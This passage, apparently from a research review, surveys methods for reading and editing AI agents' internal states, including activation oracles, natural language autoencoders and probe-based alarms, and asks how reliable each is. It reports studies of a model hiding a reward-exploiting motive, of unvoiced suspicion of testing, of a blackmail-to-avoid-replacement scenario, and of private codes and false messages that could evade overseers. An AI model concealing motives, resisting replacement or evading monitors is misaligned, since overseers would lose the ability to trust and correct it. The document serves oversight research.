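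Roy and colleagues measured correlational faithfulness using only readouts from moments when the agent was in the middle room. The language form doesn't give room probabilities directly, so they computed how likely the decoder was to produce each of the four possible sentences and scaled these values to add up to 1. The test of causal faithfulness injects a message indicating a random room, and an agent that ignored the message would enter that room about a quarter of the time. They averaged the results over five to ten training runs per method.

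The CST agents and the agents with ordinary or re-routed decoders had similar correlational faithfulness. An overseer who only compared readouts with behaviour could not have told them apart.

The agents differed clearly when one-hot messages were injected. With the ordinary decoder, the messages had no effect, because the wiring prevents them from influencing what the agent does. Re-routing raised causal faithfulness slightly above chance, an effect that Roy and colleagues call relatively tiny. All three versions of CST raised it substantially. The agents all earned similarly high reward, so training them to use their own messages did not obviously reduce performance in this task.

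The language results were weaker. CST-RL still had a strong effect and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted learning or left the agent unresponsive to the message. Roy and colleagues suspect that the language form does worse because it covers one tag instead of four. If a reset comes just before the agent touches the dax, a sentence about the dax does not help it find the gavagai on the next trial. The same limitation may explain the poor CST-MR results, since a sentence that picks one of four rooms provides very little information for reconstructing the state of 512 units.

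### Steering the agent by its readout

Roy and colleagues also tested whether injecting true messages could help the agent. They shuffled the tags on every trial, which made the agent's memory of earlier trials useless, and injected a correct message at the start of each one. One-hot messages gave the positions of all four tags, while language messages gave only the position of the instructed tag. For comparison, they measured the agent's reward without injected messages, both when the tags were shuffled on every trial and when they never moved.

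With the injected messages, CST agents could find the right ducks and earn more reward, and those trained with CST-RL gained the most. The agents must have used the messages' content, because a message that only disturbed their memory would not send them to the correct room so reliably.

Anyone with access to the channel that lets an overseer correct a mistaken agent can also use it to mislead the agent. In the test of causal faithfulness, the injected rooms were random, so about three in four of the messages were false, and the CST agents often followed them anyway.

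An overseer can also steer the agent only through what the message can express, which in DaxDucks is the position of a tag. To keep the agent out of the red room, the overseer would have to send a false message that the duck is somewhere else. Roy and colleagues expect that messages could also describe goals and plans with suitable training data, but their experiments cover only beliefs about the environment.

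### What the memory reset leaves open

Training always reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode, so editing the message works only if the memory is also reset. This seriously limits monitoring, as an example with two boxes shows. Let g be +1 if the agent remembers the key in the red box, −1 if it remembers it in the blue box, and 0 before it has seen the key. Let z be +1 for the message "red" and −1 for "blue". Suppose the agent opens the red box when g + z/2 is positive and the blue box when it is negative.

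If we reset g to 0 and inject "blue", the sum is −0.5 and the agent opens the blue box, so it passes the test. But if g is 1 and we edit the message without a reset, the sum is 0.5 and the agent still opens the red box. The agent already gets full reward in ordinary episodes and after resets, so CST-RL cannot increase its reward by changing it. A good score after a reset shows that the agent can act on its message, but not that it relies on the message in ordinary operation.

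Resetting to later moments should help. Suppose the agent sees someone move the key from the red box to the blue one, and the training procedure then restores a memory from before the move. Now g is 1 and the message is "blue", so the agent earns the reward only if the message outweighs the memory, for example if it acts on g + 2z. Editing the message would then work without a reset. Roy and colleagues proposed this more general version but did not test it.

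It would also ease another limit. An agent that restarts with a blank memory depends on the message for everything relevant that it can't currently see. A message can hold all of this when there are four ducks, but not in a complex environment, where the agent would have to combine a partial message with what it remembers.

The method also needs labels. Roy and colleagues had the true position of every tag at every step, and they leave open how well the message would work with fewer labels or in situations the labels do not cover. Training on true positions can also make the message more accurate than the agent's own belief. In the crooked-lid example, the readout was "blue" but the agent opened the red box. An agent that followed its own message would go to the blue box, so the readout would match its behaviour because the agent had adopted the decoder's answer.

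The CST-PD loss suggests a way to check the running agent without editing it. An overseer could run a reset copy alongside the agent, give the copy the agent's current message and compare the two policies. If the copy heads for the red room and the agent for the blue one, the agent is probably acting on something the message leaves out. Roy and colleagues use this comparison only for training.

### Making the policy read an explicit belief

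In a CST agent, the message only influences the memory, and the policy still reads the whole memory. A stricter design gives the policy a belief instead of the memory. In Xiao's belief-state RWKV, from April 2026, the policy and the critic read only two sets of numbers, μ for the agent's estimate and Σ for its uncertainty.

In Xiao's pilot, a hidden label is +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus random noise whose strength σ varies between episodes. The agent can wait for another observation, with a penalty of 0.05, or guess the label, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If two observations average 0.5, the label is almost certainly +1 when σ is 0.3, but the probability is only 0.80 when σ is 1.2, so another observation may be worth the penalty. Because the agent does not know σ, it needs a measure of uncertainty as well as a running average.

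The agent's memory can affect its action only through μ and Σ. However, reward alone does not ensure that these numbers mean what their names suggest. In the full architecture that Xiao proposes, learned linear maps compute both from the memory, so training could scramble them as it can any hidden state, and an overseer would still need a decoder to read them.

Editing μ and Σ would also have only a brief effect, because the network computes them from its recurrent memory at each step and does not feed them back into it. If we overwrote them, the policy would use the new values for one step, and then the network would compute fresh ones from the unedited memory.

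The bottleneck earned almost the same average reward as the plain recurrent summary. When the noise was stronger than in training, it earned 0.650 against the summary's 0.643. Xiao also trained the numbers towards the correct belief from the simulator, to try to tie them to their intended meaning. This lowered the reward under stronger noise to 0.634. With so few training runs and such small differences, the pilot does not establish that giving the belief a fixed meaning makes an agent less robust.

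### Writing the belief in words

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) represent the agent's belief as a list of English sentences. The agent consists of two language models. At each step, the belief model receives the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, and writes an updated list. The policy model then chooses an action based on the goal, the updated list and the same observation, without access to the earlier history.

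Each statement has one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". The instructions give the example "It is *confirmed* that I am in the kitchen." The list must cover the agent's location, the exits, the relevant objects, what the agent is carrying and its progress. It must not include plans, so an overseer can read what the agent takes to be true but not what it intends to do.

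The current observation still reaches the policy directly, so an agent that sees a key in an open box can take it whatever the belief text contains. But if the agent saw the key ten steps ago, that information can reach the policy only through the belief text. An edit to the text can also last, because the belief model reads the previous text when it writes the next one. Changing "the key is in the red box" to "the key is in the blue box" should affect the agent until an observation contradicts it.

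Singh and colleagues trained both models with reinforcement learning on Quest, a set of text adventures in which the agent explores rooms, opens things and collects a target object. They tested the agent on harder Quest games and on two other kinds, a treasure hunt in a maze and a cooking game. The table gives the percentage of games won and the average number of steps with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The first row shows a comparison agent that reads the full history and was also trained with reinforcement learning on the same games.

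| Agent | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no written belief | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 30 |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 35 |
| Without rewards for accurate beliefs | 72.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 | 37 |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 79.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 | 50 |
| Belief model left untrained by reward | 77.5 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 56.7 | 53 |
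| Plain summary as the belief | 61.5 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 60 |

The written belief helped on average, partly because it stays about the same length, while a full history grows until it no longer fits into the model's input. However, the agent with the written belief did worse at cooking and took more steps overall. It also has to run a second language model at every step, and Singh and colleagues first trained that model on examples from GPT 5.4 mini to teach it the format.

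The lower rows suggest that the policy depends on the belief, since its success falls sharply when the belief gets worse. This evidence is indirect because Singh and colleagues measured how often the agent succeeded and how accurate its beliefs were, but not how the policy responded to edited statements.

The third row matters to anyone who wants to read the belief. During training, the agent was rewarded when another language model judged its statements to be true and up to date. Removing these rewards lowered success in Quest and Treasure but raised it in Cooking from 69 to 82 per cent. The belief a judge considers accurate is therefore not always the one that helps the policy most.

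The full reward for the belief model is

R = r_format · ¼ (r_tracking + r_correct + r_diversity + r_success)

The format term removes the whole reward if the list breaks the rules. The next two terms come from the judge. r_diversity is higher when the list uses all seven labels equally often, and r_success depends on whether the agent wins.

The diversity term can reward a wrong label. Suppose the agent has directly observed ten facts and correctly labels all ten "confirmed". If it changes one label to "probable", the judge gives that statement half credit, so r_correct falls from 1 to 0.95. But r_diversity rises from 0 to about 0.17, and the total reward goes up.

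This may be one reason the labels understate what the agent has learned. Singh and colleagues found that at least 95 per cent of statements labelled "confirmed" were true, but so were 68 per cent of those labelled "unknown" early on and 54 per cent later. They also computed a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with 0 being perfect. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps, which is still worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a probability of 50 per cent. The score is poor partly because "unknown" is counted as a probability of about 0, although not knowing whether a statement is true is different from thinking it false.

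The words could also carry information that an overseer does not notice. The belief model gets part of its reward when the policy succeeds, so the two models could learn to use the order of the statements, or the choice between two similar phrases, as a private code. Singh and colleagues do not report such a code, but an overseer could test for one by rewording and reordering the statements without changing their meaning. If the agent then acts differently, the policy depends on more than the statements' meaning.

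## Are descriptions in free language more informative, and are they true?

Most of the decoders described so far could output only options someone had chosen in advance, such as a colour, a direction or a word from a short list. They could not report a crooked lid unless someone had included it as an option. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's internal vectors in ordinary sentences, could in principle describe anything. However, the verbalisers discussed here read transformer language models, not recurrent agents that play games.

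A recurrent agent stores all the information it has kept in one vector, m(t). A transformer instead computes a vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers, and it can look back at the activations of earlier tokens when it processes a new one. If a description of one activation leaves out the key's position, the transformer may still hold that position at another token. An overseer could learn more from the same omission in a description of m(t), because the recurrent agent has nowhere else to store the position.

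It is also easier to start building a verbaliser for a language model. The verbaliser usually begins as a copy of the model whose activations it will describe, so it already has similar internal vectors and can write English. An agent that has only learned to open boxes can't produce language, so someone would have to connect its hidden state to a separate language model and train that model on captions, perhaps from the simulator's record of each episode.

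The arguments about what a training method rewards don't depend on the kind of network, so they should also apply to recurrent agents, though the accuracy figures may not.

### Asking questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, much as Das and colleagues' decoder answered questions about a room. Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, fine-tuned with some further training.

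To ask about three activations, the researchers give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder and v is the activation from the other model. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

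This could be a problem for an agent's memory. In the earlier example of a memory that keeps a running score for each box, one flash over red gives the scores (−0.36, −2.30, −2.30, −2.30), and a second flash doubles every number. The two vectors have the same direction, so an oracle built this way could not distinguish a belief of 0.7 from one of 0.94, which require different actions. Losing the vector's length probably matters less in a transformer, whose layers rescale vectors before using them.

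The oracle's training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions given to the model, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate; yes-or-no questions about a text; and questions about which tokens come just before or after the ones that produced the activations. In all three, the correct answer comes from the text or a label attached to it.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave the oracles a harder test, using 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a model secretly followed encoded instructions, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. Across four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that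 looks inside the model, and on three of the four they matched or beat methods that only talk to it.

These results are notable because the oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model during training. But at 21 per cent accuracy, about four out of five answers were wrong. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, "What is the secret word?" presupposes that there is one, and a language model can usually produce a plausible answer.

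### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which they developed at the AI company Anthropic. It uses two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average squared error,

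L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so this method also discards length.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't flow back through a written description, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

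The score for a trained pair is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore start by training both models on summaries of texts. They had another language model write these summaries by imagining what a model reading each text would be attending to. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style. Training on the summaries alone gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

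Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

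They saw the same pattern in four other conversations, where the descriptions named the language of the coming reply and rarely any other, so they suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples. These are strong corroboration because they exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph also showed that an early answer ending in 91 outweighed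 the tool's result.

The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An overseer who read only the description at that token might have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. This is harder to corroborate because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations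 about designing evaluations.

The researchers then tried to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They added vectors to its activations that were meant to raise or lower that suspicion, and the share of flagged transcripts moved in the expected direction on all six tests. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it the same on all eleven tests, though some of the differences were within the noise.

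This supports using the descriptions to compare one situation with another, but a figure of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being in a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the method also flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model voiced suspicion, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it.

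In a separate test, a language model audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This version's training data described a fictional study of flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit those flaws and conceal that it did so. With an NLA, the auditor could discover the motive without access to the training data. Tools based on sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

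The verbaliser may have succeeded partly by drawing on its own knowledge as well as on the activations. It began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had absorbed the fictional study too. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate these two sources. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later one named particular flaws but not the motive that connected them.

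### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose a hidden state stores 100 yes-or-no facts, each as +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one of them is which of two boxes holds the key. A description gets the other 99 facts right but names the wrong box. If the reconstructor sets all 100 values as described, the squared error is 4, while guessing the average would give 100, so the FVE is 0.96. The description would also be easy to match to its own vector among thousands, because an unrelated vector would differ from it on about 50 facts.

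The reconstructor can also learn to undo consistent errors in the descriptions. If the verbaliser always wrote "red" for the blue box and "blue" for the red one, the reconstructor could swap them back, and reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was wrong about the key.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes identification from discrimination. Identification means using a description to pick out its source activation from other activations. Discrimination means favouring a true account of that activation over a similar but false one. NLA training rewards identification but never compares a true account with a false one.

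Denamganaï tested this on a publicly released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to score an account c of activation h:

score = cos( AR(c), h )

The cosine is 1 when the rebuilt vector and the real one point in the same direction. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the original description's score with those of eight descriptions from other conversations. The original scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

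Another language model then made one claim in each description false by changing only a few words, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A further model checked that the meaning had changed. Across 35 conversations, the original now beat the altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 47.1 to 72.8), which is compatible with guessing.

On average, falsifying one claim moved the rebuilt vector only 0.06 degrees further from the real activation. A light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees further, and substituting a description from another conversation moved it 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to light rewording than to a false claim.

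A weakness of the comparison is that it assumes the original description is true. If the verbaliser was already wrong to write "trademark", the test would be comparing two false claims, and a score near 50 per cent would be unsurprising. Denamganaï also treats the reconstructor's score as an upper limit on what a human overseer could learn, since the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser and the test gives it the real activation. That is doubtful, because a person who reads "trademark" can easily tell that the description does not say "copyright". They can't tell, however, whether "trademark" is right. The experiment is better evidence that training would hardly have penalised the verbaliser for writing the wrong word.

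It also covers only one released NLA, and only those claims that someone could check against the conversation. True and false claims about what the model intends might be easier or harder to tell apart.

Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Denamganaï cites Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev thought the high retrieval score mostly showed that the loop from vector to text and back was working.

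Zhang and Turner trained one NLA from sensible starting descriptions and another from implausible ones. Their final reconstruction scores were almost the same, with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning, and 0.7 per cent of the second's. The plausibility of the claims apparently depended more on the starting descriptions than on reconstruction.

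Private codes seem to be a smaller problem so far. Both groups looked for them in NLAs by rewording the descriptions, the kind of test the previous section proposed for an agent's written beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. In Denamganaï's test, the median rewording by an outside model did 2.1 per cent as much damage as substituting a description from another conversation. But for 5 per cent of rewordings the figure was above 25 per cent, and nothing in the text shows which ones these will be.

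A description can also be true but contain nothing new to the overseer. A good summary of a conversation would be enough to identify the activation, but the overseer can already read the conversation. Denamganaï reports that Li and colleagues found existing tests of verbalisers can be solved from the transcript alone. Verbalisers therefore need the same baseline as any other decoder, one that gets only the visible text.

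### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs' descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

They suggest trusting general themes more than names, quotations and other details. Claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Repetition may be weaker evidence for a recurrent agent, because its hidden states at neighbouring steps are often nearly identical and could lead a verbaliser to repeat the same mistake.

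The reconstructor could in principle be used to check whether the claims in a description are true. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to rely on for any single claim.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce such inventions with a method called AVPO. An oracle reads the activation and answers the question in one step, so an overseer can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a poor reading or a poor guess. AVPO instead uses two models. The first, the inverter, reconstructs the original text from the activation, and the second answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. The overseer can then check whether that text supports the answer.

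After basic training, the inverter writes eight reconstructions for each activation, which receive the reward

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G and D measure how well the second model can answer questions about the main point and the details. A measures how well the names and numbers match those in the original text. Further training then makes the inverter favour high-reward reconstructions over low-reward ones.

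The researchers tested AVPO on one-sentence summaries of medical notes, a kind of text it was not trained on. They compared it with an Activation Oracle and two other question-answering verbalisers, LatentQA and UAV. The table gives percentages, and the last row shows the result of answering with no text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Main complaint recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
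| Activation Oracle | 1 | 99 | 99 | 52 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| UAV | 8 | 87 | 100 | 46 |
| AVPO, basic training only | 0 | 6 | 96 | 38 |
| AVPO, full training | 3 | 10 | 70 | 51 |
| No text | 0 | 0 | 70 | 11 |

AVPO's output rarely contained either an invented name or the right one. Most of the improvement was present after basic training, so it probably comes from separating the two steps and not from the reward. The full training improved results on the main complaint, but the patient's sex was then correct no more often than with no text. It also made the output repetitive. On the researchers' main test set, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6 to 28 per cent.

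AVPO rewards the inverter for reconstructing the text the model received, so it can teach the inverter to be accurate about the input but not about what the model concluded from it. In the key task, a similar method might show which past observations remain in the agent's hidden state. It would not show whether the agent understood what the crooked lid meant, for the same reason that a decoder trained on the key's true position may not show what the agent believes.

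Zhao and colleagues also found that a small model from the Qwen family could learn to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and that it scored slightly higher than an inverter based on Llama itself. This is encouraging for recurrent agents because a verbaliser doesn't have to be a copy of the model it reads, although both models here were language models.

### When to believe an oracle's answer

An overseer could tolerate frequent mistakes if there were some sign of when the oracle was wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for such a sign using four oracles and models that each hide one of 20 secret words.

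The simplest approach was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the original question 20 times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. In the third, the researchers calculated how probable each of the 20 words was as an answer and picked the most probable one, instead of letting the oracle write freely.

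The next table shows how often the answers were correct and how well each confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. We measure separation by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Oracle for | Correct, free answer (%) | Correct, choice of 20 words (%) | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement over 20 answers | AUROC, choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
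| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement across 20 answers was informative for all four oracles. In one example, the stated confidence was 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

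Choosing from the 20 words worked best. Most wrong free answers were words outside the candidate list, such as "secret" or "password", which often came from the question. So the oracle had extracted more information than its written answers showed.

The best scores require a list of possible answers, and with such a list the verbaliser does much the same job as an ordinary decoder with fixed labels. An overseer looking for something unexpected has no list and must rely on agreement among repeated answers. Agreement only measures the oracle's consistency, so an oracle with a systematic fault could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

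### Blind spots from training

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports a fault of this kind. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on activations from these models, expecting that an oracle trained on the "leaf" model might become especially good at finding "leaf".

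Oracles were worst at finding a model's secret word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. For models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the word game, these oracles found the exact word 35 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94 per cent for an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each tended to miss their own word. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

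Linear probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own internal vectors far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. When the researchers removed the effects of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers, the probability of the correct word rose again. The oracles were also often confident in a wrong word, so a confidence score may not expose the problem.

A likely reason is that the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training but never helped it answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The same could happen with a recurrent agent. If a verbaliser is trained on recordings in which the agent always expects the blue box to be empty, and no caption mentions this, nothing teaches the verbaliser to report the expectation, and it may learn to leave it out. An overseer could reduce the risk by training the verbaliser on several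 different agents, or on a version of the agent from before the suspected fault appeared.

Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser also started from a model with a secret, but its descriptions did reveal the motive, so training a verbaliser from such a model does not always create a blind spot.

### Does a named influence change the outcome?

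A description may correctly name something that the model represents, but the model's behaviour may not depend on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward appeared in the descriptions, but they showed the model considering both odd and even answers without having settled on either, which left open whether the formula had changed the answer. The researchers had to remove the formula to find out that it had, because the model then always gave an odd number.

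They also tested the description by editing it. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised", rebuilt a vector from each version, and used the difference to push the model's activation:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

After a push of strength α, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which words it favoured. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

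A similar edit worked less consistently when the model was writing a poem. The descriptions suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the descriptions, the model switched its rhyme about half the time. As with other interventions, this does not show that the model normally relies on the same information.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, argues that a description mentioning a concept is not evidence that the rest of the network uses that concept. Munigety tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A sparse autoencoder found features that were strongly active for one name. Deleting 15 of them at once still left the model correct on 98 per cent of the sentences, and the features most specific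 to a name tended to have less effect on the answer.

This is an informal study by one independent researcher, who used one small model and about 20 minutes of computing. It tested features rather than written descriptions, so it supports the warning about verbalisers only by analogy. Still, the warning is right in principle, because in the earlier example with the coloured sign, a verbaliser could truthfully write "the agent remembers a red sign" even though the agent ignores signs.

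## How good an alarm is a readout during operation?

Suppose opening the green box in the key task would start a fire. We could train a decoder to estimate, from the hidden state at each step, how likely the agent is to open that box before the episode ends. If an estimate exceeded a set threshold, the overseer, probably a program, would pause the agent, block the next action or call a person.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) sets out this loop for robots, using probes that read the activations of the network controlling the robot. If s(t) is the score at step t and δ is the threshold, the alarm comes at

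T = min { t : s(t) > δ }

or never, if the score stays at or below δ. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes with an alarm at any step. A lower threshold catches more dangerous episodes, and catches them earlier, but also raises more false alarms.

### Rare dangers and long episodes

Say one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous episodes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 episodes, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8 per cent. In general, the share of real alarms is

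π d / (π d + (1 − π) f)

where π is the share of dangerous episodes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If one episode in ten were dangerous, 91 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Tests often contain far more dangerous episodes than ordinary operation does, so they can make a monitor look much more precise than it will be.

Whether it is good enough for 8 per cent of alarms to be correct depends on how the overseer responds to them. Reviewing only the flagged recordings saves a lot of work, because a person checks 1,089 recordings instead of 100,000 and still finds 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. But a system that shuts the agent down at every alarm would do so wrongly 999 times.

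The 1 per cent in this example applies to whole episodes, but a decoder produces a score at every step. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an episode of 900 steps, like those of Das and colleagues, has a false alarm with probability

1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

With the same 90 per cent detection rate, only about one alarm in 660 would then be real. To keep the false-alarm rate for whole episodes at 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about one in 90,000.

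Errors at different steps are rarely independent. Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each of n readings has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 1. It is lowest when the false alarms all fall in the same few episodes.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a linear probe as an alarm on a language-model agent that held a secret, such as an access token, and had orders not to share it. A second agent pressed it for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the probe read the first agent's activations before each of its outputs. Raghav set the probe's threshold before the test so that it flagged 5 per cent of outputs in separate control conversations where nobody asked for the secret. Episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 outputs, so independent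 errors at that rate would have put at least one flag in about 69 per cent of them, compared with the 59 per cent that Raghav observed.

The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks in Qwen3-32B, and 24 per cent of the outputs it flagged were real leaks. That may be acceptable if each flag only sends one output for review. But if each flag stopped the agent, the overseer would interrupt more than half of the harmless episodes. With a threshold strict enough to interrupt only about one in 20 harmless episodes, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Raghav chose that threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes interrupted 29 per cent of harmless test episodes.

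### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC measures how often a monitor scores a dangerous case above a safe one, across all such pairs, but a strict limit on false alarms makes the threshold depend only on the few highest-scoring safe cases. If eight in every 100 safe cases score above every dangerous case, and the other 92 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.92. Yet any threshold that allows only five false alarms per 100 safe cases misses every dangerous case.

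Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent, Qwen2.5-7B, would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool output it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10 per cent, raised false alarms in 18.7 and 20.0 per cent of cases. Gao counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt among ten at the same task triggered one, which is stricter than judging a single attempt. The test also fell just short of the 40 dangerous cases Gao had required in advance.

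Setting a strict threshold takes many safe episodes. The most cautious choice is the highest score among m of them. If more than a share α of all safe episodes would score above that value, then all m must have come from the remaining, lower-scoring share, which happens with probability less than (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ′, we need

m ≥ log δ′ / log(1 − α)

For 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, the calculation requires 59 independent safe cases, and for a rate of at most 1 per cent it requires 299. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, too few for any threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate of even 10 per cent, so Gao set none. The calculation also assumes that future episodes resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any unsafe episodes.

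### Combining readings over time

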